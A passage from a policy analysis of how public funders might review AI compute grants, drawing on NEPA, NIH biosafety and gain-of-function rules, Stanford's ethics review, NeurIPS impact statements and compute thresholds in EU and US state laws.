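Delay can be a bigger burden than the paperwork. The Board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and construction had still not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog, Kavanaugh complained that courts had made agencies so afraid of lawsuits that they took longer and wrote longer and longer statements. Since 2023 the Act has limited a full statement to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting citations and appendices. Even NEPA's shorter document,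 the environmental assessment, has a deadline of one year, about four times as long as the consortium's whole training run.

If a programme makes 500 awards a year and a full assessment takes 40 hours of staff time, assessing every project would take 20,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 12 people. If five of those projects could lead to serious harm, that is 4,000 hours for each of the five, even if reviewers recognise them all. If an official first spent one hour on each project and picked out 25 for full assessment, the total would fall to 500 + (25 × 40), or 1,500 hours, but the one-hour check might miss some of the five.

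NEPA already sorts federal actions in roughly this way. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that at least 95% of actions under the Act have historically fallen into "categorical exclusions", which cover types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. About 4% needed an environmental assessment, and 1% or fewer needed a full environmental impact statement. Opponents took fewer than 1% of actions to court.

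These figures partly answer the objection by showing that a law can cover a vast number of decisions and still examine very few of them closely. The delays may still matter, because the few actions with full statements may include the largest projects. Fear of a lawsuit can also slow an agency down even if nobody sues, and opponents who sue can cause a delay even if they lose. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, counts 18 NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost. One of those cases involved the Utah railway, which still waited for years.

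Categorical exclusions also depend on experience. Agencies have repaired thousands of roads and know roughly what usually happens. A compute funder has no comparable record yet of which projects led to harmful systems, so its early exclusions would be partly guesswork. Some, such as one for simulations of ocean currents, would still be easy to defend.

Waiting can also increase the total work. If 200 hospitals buy the consortium's model and each spends 40 hours on an assessment, they will spend 8,000 hours in total. Much of that time would go on the same questions about training data, which the consortium could have answered once when it applied. Each hospital would still have to assess how the model is used in its own wards, but the burden argument supports a short early review of the shared questions at least as well as it supports waiting.

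### Political conditions

If a funder can refuse money because of what a project might do, a later government can choose which effects justify refusal. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, shows how this might happen. It recommends that the federal government withhold AI-related funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations. Agencies with discretionary AI funds would consider a state's regulatory climate when making awards, and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The plan also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent".

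Under this policy, a Colorado university could lose an award because of the state's law on AI impact assessments, which its researchers don't control. The federal government would then be using its money to discourage reviews of deployment, almost the opposite of what supporters of funding conditions want. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised the Colorado law. It told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a federal broadband programme's funding, as far as the law allowed, from states with "onerous" AI laws.

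One reply is that the government wrote these policies without any impact-assessment requirement for compute, so refusing to create one would not have stopped it. Waiting until deployment doesn't keep politics out either. GSA's purchasing clause lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and officials could abuse that clause as easily as a question on a grant form.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a biased reviewer can do more damage at the funding stage than at deployment. If one hospital rejects the consortium's model for political reasons, the consortium can try another. But the model may never be built if the ministry refuses the computing time, and then nobody will be able to show that the official was wrong.

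The courts offer some protection. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the US Supreme Court let Congress withhold part of a state's highway money if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But it said that conditions on federal grants must be clear and relate to the purpose of the programme. A condition about the security of a supercomputer would pass that test much more easily than one about a state's unrelated laws. Still, a lawsuit can last for years, and the applicant has no machine time while it continues.

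A narrow review form would do more to prevent abuse. Before inviting applications, the ministry could publish a short list of questions limited to the project itself, such as where the data come from and who can copy the trained model. An official would then find it hard to reject a medical project because of the applicant's politics or the laws of its state. But the form would also leave out many social effects that supporters of early review care about, so they would have to accept that loss or trust the ministry with more discretion.

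### The dentist's new assistant

The case for waiting until deployment depends on the assumption that the organisation using a system will know what it is for. Ball disputes this in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional after the 2024 election, before he joined the White House and helped draft the AI Action Plan.

Ball begins with a case in which he accepts that requiring an assessment may be reasonable. A bank wants to train a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. The old records may reflect discrimination, since until 1974 a bank could refuse to lend to a woman who had no male co-signer. The model does one job, the bank is already used to regulation, and introducing the system takes time and money anyway.

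Then he imagines a dentist with a small practice who asks a powerful general-purpose model to help with invoices and routine forms. The model fills in the forms within seconds. It then designs a system that could cut the office's paperwork time by 80%, including the software and a staff guide. Within a minute, it has also built a statistical model of patients' future dental needs and proposed new prices that could raise revenue by 11–14%.

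Under the Colorado law, which Ball uses as his example, a company would need an assessment for AI that significantly affects whether people get health care or what they pay for it. The dentist would have to describe the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits. But the dentist has little idea what the model can do and would have to use it to find out. Ball calls this a Catch-22. Asking the model to write the assessment might not help, because that use could also need an assessment.

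He expects larger companies to respond by putting a committee in charge of AI, watching what employees do with it, and sticking to a plan after it stops making sense. He would exempt general-purpose generative models from these laws.

A reader replied below the essay that it would be irresponsible for the dentist to change a business so much without knowing how the system works or whether it is trustworthy. The reader accepted that an impact assessment might be a particularly bad way to address the problem, but thought it was also bad to have no required checks.

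The reply is strong on prices. By the end of the minute, the dentist knows about one quite specific use, charging patients according to their predicted needs. The dentist can describe that use and ask whether it would make treatment more expensive for disabled or older patients, without knowing everything else the model can do. The dentist can also test the forms on invented patient records before using any of this on real people.

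The Colorado law, as passed in 2024, also required less of small businesses than the story suggests. It exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees from writing an assessment if they met certain conditions, including that they did not train the system on their own data. The dentist could probably have used the model for invoices without writing an assessment, but the pricing system might have lost the exemption because the model built it from the practice's patient records.

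Ball's objection is more persuasive for ordinary office work that keeps changing. Staff might use the model for appointment letters on Monday and for insurance disputes on Thursday. An assessment that listed every intended use would soon be out of date, and a practice that had to keep rewriting it might forbid new uses instead. The Energy Department had a similar problem with Copilot.

If Ball is right, the case for waiting until deployment is somewhat weaker for general-purpose models, because it rested mainly on users knowing what they would use the model for. But his example is an even stronger objection to a full assessment at the funding stage, because a dentist who cannot list the model's uses still knows far more about dentistry than a ministry did when it funded the compute two years earlier.

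The bank, by contrast, can describe its loan model's single purpose before training begins. If it needed public compute, the ministry could ask about discrimination in the old records at that point and get a useful answer. How early a reviewer can assess the effects therefore depends partly on how general the model is, and a single rule about timing would be a bad fit for either the bank or the dentist.

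For a general-purpose model, the ministry and the dentist would do better to ask narrower questions. The ministry can ask about training data and security. The dentist can let the model fill in forms this week but hold back the new prices until someone has checked who they would affect.

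## What happened when other research was reviewed at the funding stage?

Since the 1970s, American biologists have had to accept some reviews of their experiments to receive public money, most of which comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Computing researchers have less experience with such reviews, but since 2020 Stanford University has withheld some AI grants until applicants have discussed the possible harms of their projects with a panel.

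### A field test in California

In 1976 NIH issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by transplanting genetic material between organisms. The guidelines banned NIH-supported researchers from deliberately releasing engineered organisms outdoors. Two years later NIH let its director make exceptions. It also extended the guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment at an institution that received NIH funds for such research, even if someone else paid for the experiment.

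In 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked to spread altered bacteria on crops, hoping to protect them from frost. Some members of NIH's advisory committee worried about missing information, the number of sites and possible effects on rainfall. The committee approved the plan by only 7–5, with two abstentions, and the director postponed a decision. In response, the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, and the committee approved the smaller test 19–0 before any fieldwork began.

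But the committee had barely looked at the main risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), Judge Wright found only one sentence in the committee's minutes on whether the bacteria might spread beyond the site, and the evaluator had taken it almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The court upheld an order stopping the test until NIH assessed this risk properly. A committee awarding compute could easily make the same mistake, because the applicant usually knows more about the project than anyone on the committee.

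The court lifted a wider order that had stopped NIH from approving any other release. Wright reasoned that environmental law requires an assessment at the "point of commitment", and that the 1978 revision had not committed NIH to anything because the director could still refuse each experiment. By that reasoning, a ministry would not need to assess patient harm when it announces that medical models are eligible for machine time, but it might need to when it awards the 4,000 accelerators. But Wright told NIH to consider one assessment for all such releases, since more applications were coming.

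The scientists had planned to run the test in May 1984 but didn't run it until April 1987. The lawsuit caused only part of the delay, because the scientists also needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and faced local opposition. A second judge, MacKinnon, complained that the group that sued had sent no comments when NIH invited them from the public before approving the test.

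### The company on the roof

The court could stop the university's test because the university took NIH money. Companies without NIH funds could submit experiments to NIH voluntarily, and the trial court had refused to block NIH from approving those. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that NIH could review industry proposals but did not have to.

Wright thought the NIH rules still influenced companies. Firms generally followed them by choice, some states and towns required them to, and courts might use the guidelines to judge whether a company had been careless. But this influence had limits. In 1985 Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian company developing similar bacteria, tested them on trees on its own roof without permission. NIH's funding rule could not cover the test, but EPA fined the company under federal pesticide law, which regulated such releases no matter who paid for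 them.

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering research on all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026). Compliance would remain a condition of NIH awards, and each institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance every four years.

### Pathogen research since 2014

Officials later became more concerned about laboratory work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. People often call this gain-of-function research. The government has repeatedly changed the rules for funding it:

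| Date | What the government did | What happened to projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | NIH stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 |
| December 2017 | Ended the pause and had the health department review risky proposals before funding | The department had examined only three by early 2023 |
| May 2024 | Issued a broader policy that gave research institutions more responsibility for review | Institutions had a year to prepare |
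| May 2025 | Suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, one day before the 2024 policy was to take effect | 40 projects were on hold |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for such research and required independent review of possible cases | Flagged projects stayed on hold while agencies wrote their own rules |

Three projects in about five years is very few. Few scientists may have proposed such work, or NIH staff, who decided which proposals to refer, may have overlooked some. In 2023 GAO found that the health department had no clear standard for deciding when a researcher should "reasonably" anticipate a more dangerous pathogen. Without one, staff could judge the same proposal differently, and the department would never see the proposals they didn't refer.

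Another problem is that a review at the time of an award can classify only what scientists plan to do. Before work began under a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, NIH decided that the planned experiments did not fall under its special review, but it required the group to report certain unexpected results immediately. In 2021 NIH told Congress that one experiment had produced such a result and that the group had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. The reporting condition gave NIH a second chance to step in, but it relied on the grant recipient to report such results.

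The 2024 policy merged four earlier policies and was meant to be clearer and broader. COGR, an association of research institutions, warned that it placed substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. Institutions spent a year preparing for the rules, which were due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to write a replacement within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

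Much of the burden fell on the projects on hold. About half of the 40 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), although critics pointed out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The government also stopped some antibody studies not directly linked to a pathogen. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that flagged work would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. A scientist could therefore lose more than a year even if no reviewer had found the project too dangerous.

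### The 2026 rules

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen easier to transmit and recreating an extinct one. Agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of them, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also have serious consequences for society. For projects that might fall into this category, the review works as follows:

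1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the research might qualify.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying.
3. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
4. An independent body reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
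5. If the agency funds the project, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year.

The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements from scientists who said their work did not qualify. If a statement is false, the scientist or institution can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. These measures address a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which nobody outside the funding agencies routinely checked proposals that agency staff had not referred.

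The review also continues after the award. If the work might meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Failing to report such a result can bring the same penalties, even if the result was unexpected.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in an article carried by Huxiu that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported other experts' fears that limits on carefully regulated work would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

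The policy tries to limit which outcomes reviewers must consider. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, so reviewers can ignore outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This test leaves a lot of room for disagreement, but a compute funder could use a similar one to decide which uses of a model an applicant must discuss.

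Privately funded work is the largest gap in the policy, which acknowledges that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must file a yearly report of risky work paid for by others. An institution that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Ignoring them may make it harder to win federal money later, but that matters little to a company that doesn't want any.

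The policy also does not ban purely computational research, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology. A proposal to make or modify such an agent in a laboratory would fall under the rules if it met the definitions. So the government reviews the experiment that a model may lead to, but this policy does not generally require it to review the compute grant used to train the model.

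### Checks on synthetic DNA

Biologists can order synthetic DNA and RNA from specialised suppliers. Screening means checking what a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before filling a potentially dangerous order. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that made screening a condition of funding. Researchers with federal life-sciences grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework's rules.

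The grant recipient accepts the condition, but the supplier does the checking. This has two advantages over asking for a risk statement in a grant application: the supplier sees an actual order, often long after the award, and can compare orders from many customers. If the supplier uses the same process for everyone, it also screens privately funded customers. A private customer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, because the funding condition doesn't bind either of them.

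The May 2025 order called for a revised framework within 90 days, so suppliers again faced changing rules. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) described a requirement, due on 13 October 2026, that suppliers look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance before the deadline, but Ram wrote on 2 October that the guidance had not appeared.

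A compute ministry could similarly require recipients to spend their cloud credits only with companies that verify customers and investigate warning signs of misuse. Cloud companies could copy DNA suppliers' identity checks fairly easily. Checking what customers are making would be much harder, because a DNA supplier can examine the sequence itself, while a cloud company may see only encrypted data and a heavy workload.

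### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The closest precedent in AI comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which gives grants to researchers at the university. Applicants include in their proposals a short statement of the project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first picks projects on merit, and a panel from several academic fields then reads the statements. The researchers get no money until they have completed the review.

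The panel aims to improve projects rather than reject them. If it has concerns, it asks the researchers to respond and may meet them to discuss changes. Unlike the boards that review research on human subjects, the panel considers wider effects on society.

Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who created the process, report on its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The panel considered 41 proposals, 35 of them for smaller "seed" grants. It sent 10 of those 35, or 29%, back to the researchers for further discussion. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the exclusion of people from a project's design, misuse, and data that did not represent everyone the project might affect.

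In a survey of researchers who had been through the review, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to do it again. These results are encouraging but are weak evidence that the review prevented harm. The researchers were judging their own projects, and some might have made the same changes without a panel. The changes could also have ranged from a new sentence in the plan to a different dataset. Without a comparison group, the survey can't separate these possibilities or show which risks the panel missed.

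The review takes up the time of academics who know about both technology and society, and the university has few of them. At the same 29% rate, a compute programme making 500 awards a year would have to read all 500 proposals and send about 145 back for discussion. Stanford has since extended the process to other grant programmes, but professors funded from elsewhere can avoid it. The process also gives Stanford no influence over a company's own research.

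### When researchers write the statement alone

Researchers tend to struggle to describe wider risks without help. In an experiment by the UK's engineering research council, nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list possible environmental, health and social effects. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that very few applicants discussed environmental effects and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth" because they lacked guidance on assessing impacts. The applicants who engaged more fully had brought in specialists from other fields.

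AI researchers had a similar experience when submitting finished papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement covering harms as well as benefits. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted papers. Most of the submitters spent less than two hours on the statement and wrote it with no help beyond their co-authors.

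Nearly half of the submitters did not find the task challenging, but this may be more because they took it lightly than because they did it well. Over 75% thought reviewers had ignored the statements. Some respondents said they were not qualified to assess wider impacts, and one compared the exercise to writing fiction. Asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples. The fifty respondents were volunteers and may not be typical, but their answers fit what the nanoscience applicants had said.

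Conference reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and the organisers passed 13 technically strong ones to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets, according to Prunkl and colleagues. These papers were a tiny fraction of the more than 9,000 submissions. If every team had spent two hours on its statement, the total would have been more than 18,000 hours. The statements may have made some authors think harder about their next project, but nobody can tell that from the rejections.

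Impact statements in grant applications and conference papers differ most in timing. Grant applicants can still change the design of their research but have to guess at the results. Conference authors know their results but have already done the research, so removing a dataset from the paper does not undo its use. NSF applicants also write their statements at the funding stage, but mostly about benefits. Scientists have complained that many of those statements are poor and that the requirement is confusing.

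A conference's rules can, however, apply to privately funded work, because company researchers must follow the same rules as university researchers to publish there. But a company can avoid those rules by keeping its work secret or publishing it on its own website. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative*, interviewed 25 industry researchers and found that pressure for speed and innovation, and a lack of support, affected whether they considered the social effects of their work.

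NeurIPS relaxed its requirement after one year and moved the question of negative effects into a broader checklist. This gave authors more guidance and flexibility, but researchers who had put little thought into a paragraph could put even less into a checklist.

### What a compute funder could copy

The Stanford process is the most useful model for the example grant. The ministry could choose the consortium on scientific merit, ask it for a page about risks, and hold back the accelerators until the consortium had discussed that page with an independent doctor and a patient-safety expert. These reviewers might notice that the plan included no test for missing allergies, and the consortium could add one before training.

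Doing this for every small award would work less well, because the experts' time is limited. The ministry could let most applicants declare that their work raises no serious risk and then audit some of those declarations at random, as the 2026 biology rules allow. Auditing 10% of 475 declarations would mean about 48 extra checks a year. The audits would give applicants some reason to be honest, and the ministry would learn how often risky projects got past its short form.

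The duty to stop and report could also apply during a training run. If intermediate tests showed that the clinical model could give detailed help with a dangerous biological task, the consortium would have to pause and tell the ministry, which could withhold the remaining hours. The ministry would need to define in the award which results require a pause and have someone ready to respond. Otherwise 4,000 accelerators might sit idle while officials decided what the rule meant, much as biologists waited for rules on gain-of-function research.

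The biologists' list of dangerous outcomes is harder to copy. Experts can compare a planned experiment with the seven outcomes on the list, even if they disagree about some cases. No comparable list covers all the likely harms of a general-purpose model. A list would work better for specialized models, such as those for designing viruses, than for compute funding as a whole.

Funding conditions are also likely to reach less research in AI than in academic biology. Many university laboratories depend on federal grants year after year, so NIH could extend its rules to their privately funded experiments. The ministry could do the same with universities in the consortium that expect to need public machine time again. But a company that rents its own accelerators could avoid the conditions by never applying for public machine time.

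## Can the amount of compute show how much review a grant needs?

With 500 applications a year and only a few experts, a ministry needs a quick way to decide which projects to examine closely. The amount of compute requested is an attractive guide because every application has to state it. In June 2022, when a federal task force was still planning NAIRR, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford non-profit, recommended that projects with more compute go through more review (Heim and Anderljung, 2022, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*).

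### The 2022 proposal

Under their scheme, researchers with a small allocation would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would spot-check how they used the machine time. A team with a very large allocation would go through an extended review, accept policies on publishing the model and on who could use it, and follow the AI risk framework that NIST, the US standards institute, was then writing. Heim and Anderljung also suggest outside audits and red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Alternatively, the team could give a few dozen researchers early access and pay those who find flaws.

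They chose compute because models tend to perform better when trained with more of it, and a more capable model has more uses, both good and bad. Data quality also matters, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Heim and Anderljung doubt that a reviewer can rely on the applicant's stated purpose alone. Someone could use a drug-discovery tool to design toxic chemicals, and a large general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody predicted.

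They would still let NAIRR set stricter rules for fields such as health care and biometric identification. The consortium's clinical model would therefore get closer review because of both its size and its field.

Heim and Anderljung admit that it would be hard to decide where the tiers begin. As a starting point, they suggest a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of the best current models, since developers often reported that figure. The fraction would probably have to differ by field, because the best protein-folding models need much less compute than the best language models.

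A tier defined this way moves every year. Google's PaLM, one of the best language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A top tier starting at 10% of that would have included any award above roughly 175,000 H100 hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Ten percent of that is about four times the example grant, so the consortium would drop out of the top tier, even though its model would very likely be more capable than PaLM. A relative threshold identifies the projects closest to the frontier, but the release of a larger model elsewhere doesn't make a project's own model safer.

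### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used fixed compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, identifies President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as the first real example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU and three US states now have their own thresholds.

By default, the EU AI Act places several duties on the developer of a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

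California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the figure ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following one template. California's count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Developers above the threshold have some duties whatever their size, and more if they and their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year:

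| State | Every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP | Additional duties above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise assessments of catastrophic risk |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish the same kind of report; report incidents within 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
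| Illinois, in stages | Publish the same kind of report; report incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus an independent audit every year |

The audit is the main novelty in the Illinois law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill that predates the final text, scheduled disclosure to start in 2027 and audits in 2028.

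None of these thresholds depends on who pays for the compute. A company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has the same duties whether the money came from a ministry, investors or its own profits. The hospital that later uses the model is in a different position, because companies that only use or host other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

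But the review a grant needs can also depend on who trains the model. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a publicly backed consortium that builds shared AI computers for New York's universities. A university there could train a model above the threshold on a public machine without any duties under the Act, and the only review might then come from the conditions of its grant.

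The state laws also have a narrow subject, "catastrophic risk", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the consortium's model left out a patient's allergy, that would not count as a catastrophic risk, however much compute had gone into the model.

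### The example grant, halved and doubled

If every hour goes into one training run, the example grant and awards of half and twice its size compare with the thresholds as follows, at the two utilisation rates used earlier:

| Award for 90 days | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 21% | EU threshold of 10²⁵ | State threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 accelerators | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
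| 4,000 accelerators | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | Above at 40%, below at 21% | Below |
| 8,000 accelerators | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

At 40% utilisation, the consortium would need about two years to reach the states' threshold with its 4,000 accelerators, or about 32,500 accelerators to reach it in 90 days. Even the smallest of the three awards would far exceed 10²³ FLOP, which the European Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a language model is general-purpose. If the consortium put a general-purpose model on the EU market, it would have to publish a summary of the training data, which is the information the hospital wanted.

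Whether the EU presumption applies to the grant of 4,000 accelerators thus depends on utilisation, which has almost nothing to do with patients. The ministry could instead use the total at peak speed, 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which overstates the real training compute but doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

Funders also have advantages over lawmakers in measuring compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a legal threshold raises, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, and whether compute used to generate artificial training data counts. Different states could give different answers, and developers have a reason to choose whichever method keeps them below the threshold. A funder can instead count the hours it awards, and an applicant who asks for fewer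 hours to avoid review will receive fewer.

Applicants can still split a project into two requests, or add privately rented chips to a modest public award. The ministry would have to ask about the project's total compute and rely on the applicant's word for the private part.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the 8-month rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold each year.

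If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer who needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ after t years to reach the same performance. The next table uses gains of 3x and 6x a year, and converts the results into H100 hours at 40% utilisation:

| Years from now | Compute needed at 3x a year | Compute needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP (7 million hours) | 10²⁵ FLOP (7 million hours) |
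| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (2.3 million hours) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ (1.2 million hours) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ (780,000 hours) | 2.8 × 10²³ (195,000 hours) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ (260,000 hours) | 4.6 × 10²² (33,000 hours) |

After three years at the faster rate of 6x a year, a project could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model using few enough hours to qualify for EuroHPC's quick route, which has a limit of 50,000 hours. The example grant is about an eighth of the states' 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Just under two years from now at 3x a year, or about 14 months from now at 6x, a grant of the same size could train a model as good as today's 10²⁶ FLOP models.

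These rates may not hold for every project. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the past algorithmic gain came from methods that help more at large scale, so progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. A ministry that cut its thresholds to a third every year might soon review ordinary projects.

Thresholds may also need to rise, because more developers will pass any fixed figure as compute gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators will then waste their limited attention on models well behind the frontier. A lawmaker or funder who wants to cover only the frontier should therefore raise the threshold over time, while one who wants to cover a fixed level of capability should lower it.

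California requires its technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The legislature must now make any change, whereas a ministry can usually revise its own grant terms before the next call for applications.

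### Capable models with less training compute

The newest model does not always use the most training compute. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. OpenAI seems to have gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another very large initial training run. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, so the drop may be temporary.

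Ball and Ramakrishnan give a similar example. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the mini models passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that everything after the initial training run took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as "at pretraining scale". The state laws count this compute toward the threshold. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than a FLOP of initial training, and total compute no longer predicts performance as well as it did when Heim and Anderljung wrote.

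Thresholds for training compute leave a bigger gap by ignoring inference. Models like o1 often give better answers when they have more compute to work through a question, and a developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Suppose the ministry gives its 8.64 million hours to a team that only runs an existing model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third of what training takes, so a model with 100 billion active parameters could process up to 60 trillion tokens. A training threshold would count this award as zero, which is another reason for funders to set thresholds in accelerator-hours, which include inference.

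Small awards can also produce capable models through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Imagine that a doctoral student trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens written by a much stronger model:

- 6 × 8 billion parameters × 10 billion tokens = 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per accelerator-hour = about 340 hours

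The project would fit within a 500-hour award, as long as the student got the text from someone else's computer. The small model would not match its teacher at everything, but it could do the chosen task surprisingly well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

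New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The student's project would have cost about $1,300, far below that threshold. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version uses California's definition of the models covered. It has no separate test for distillation.

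Specialised biological models need little compute compared with the largest language models. Biden's executive order therefore set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The ministry's 4,000 accelerators would reach that figure in less than 18 hours. The largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The six-operations rule puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the ministry's accelerators 16 days.

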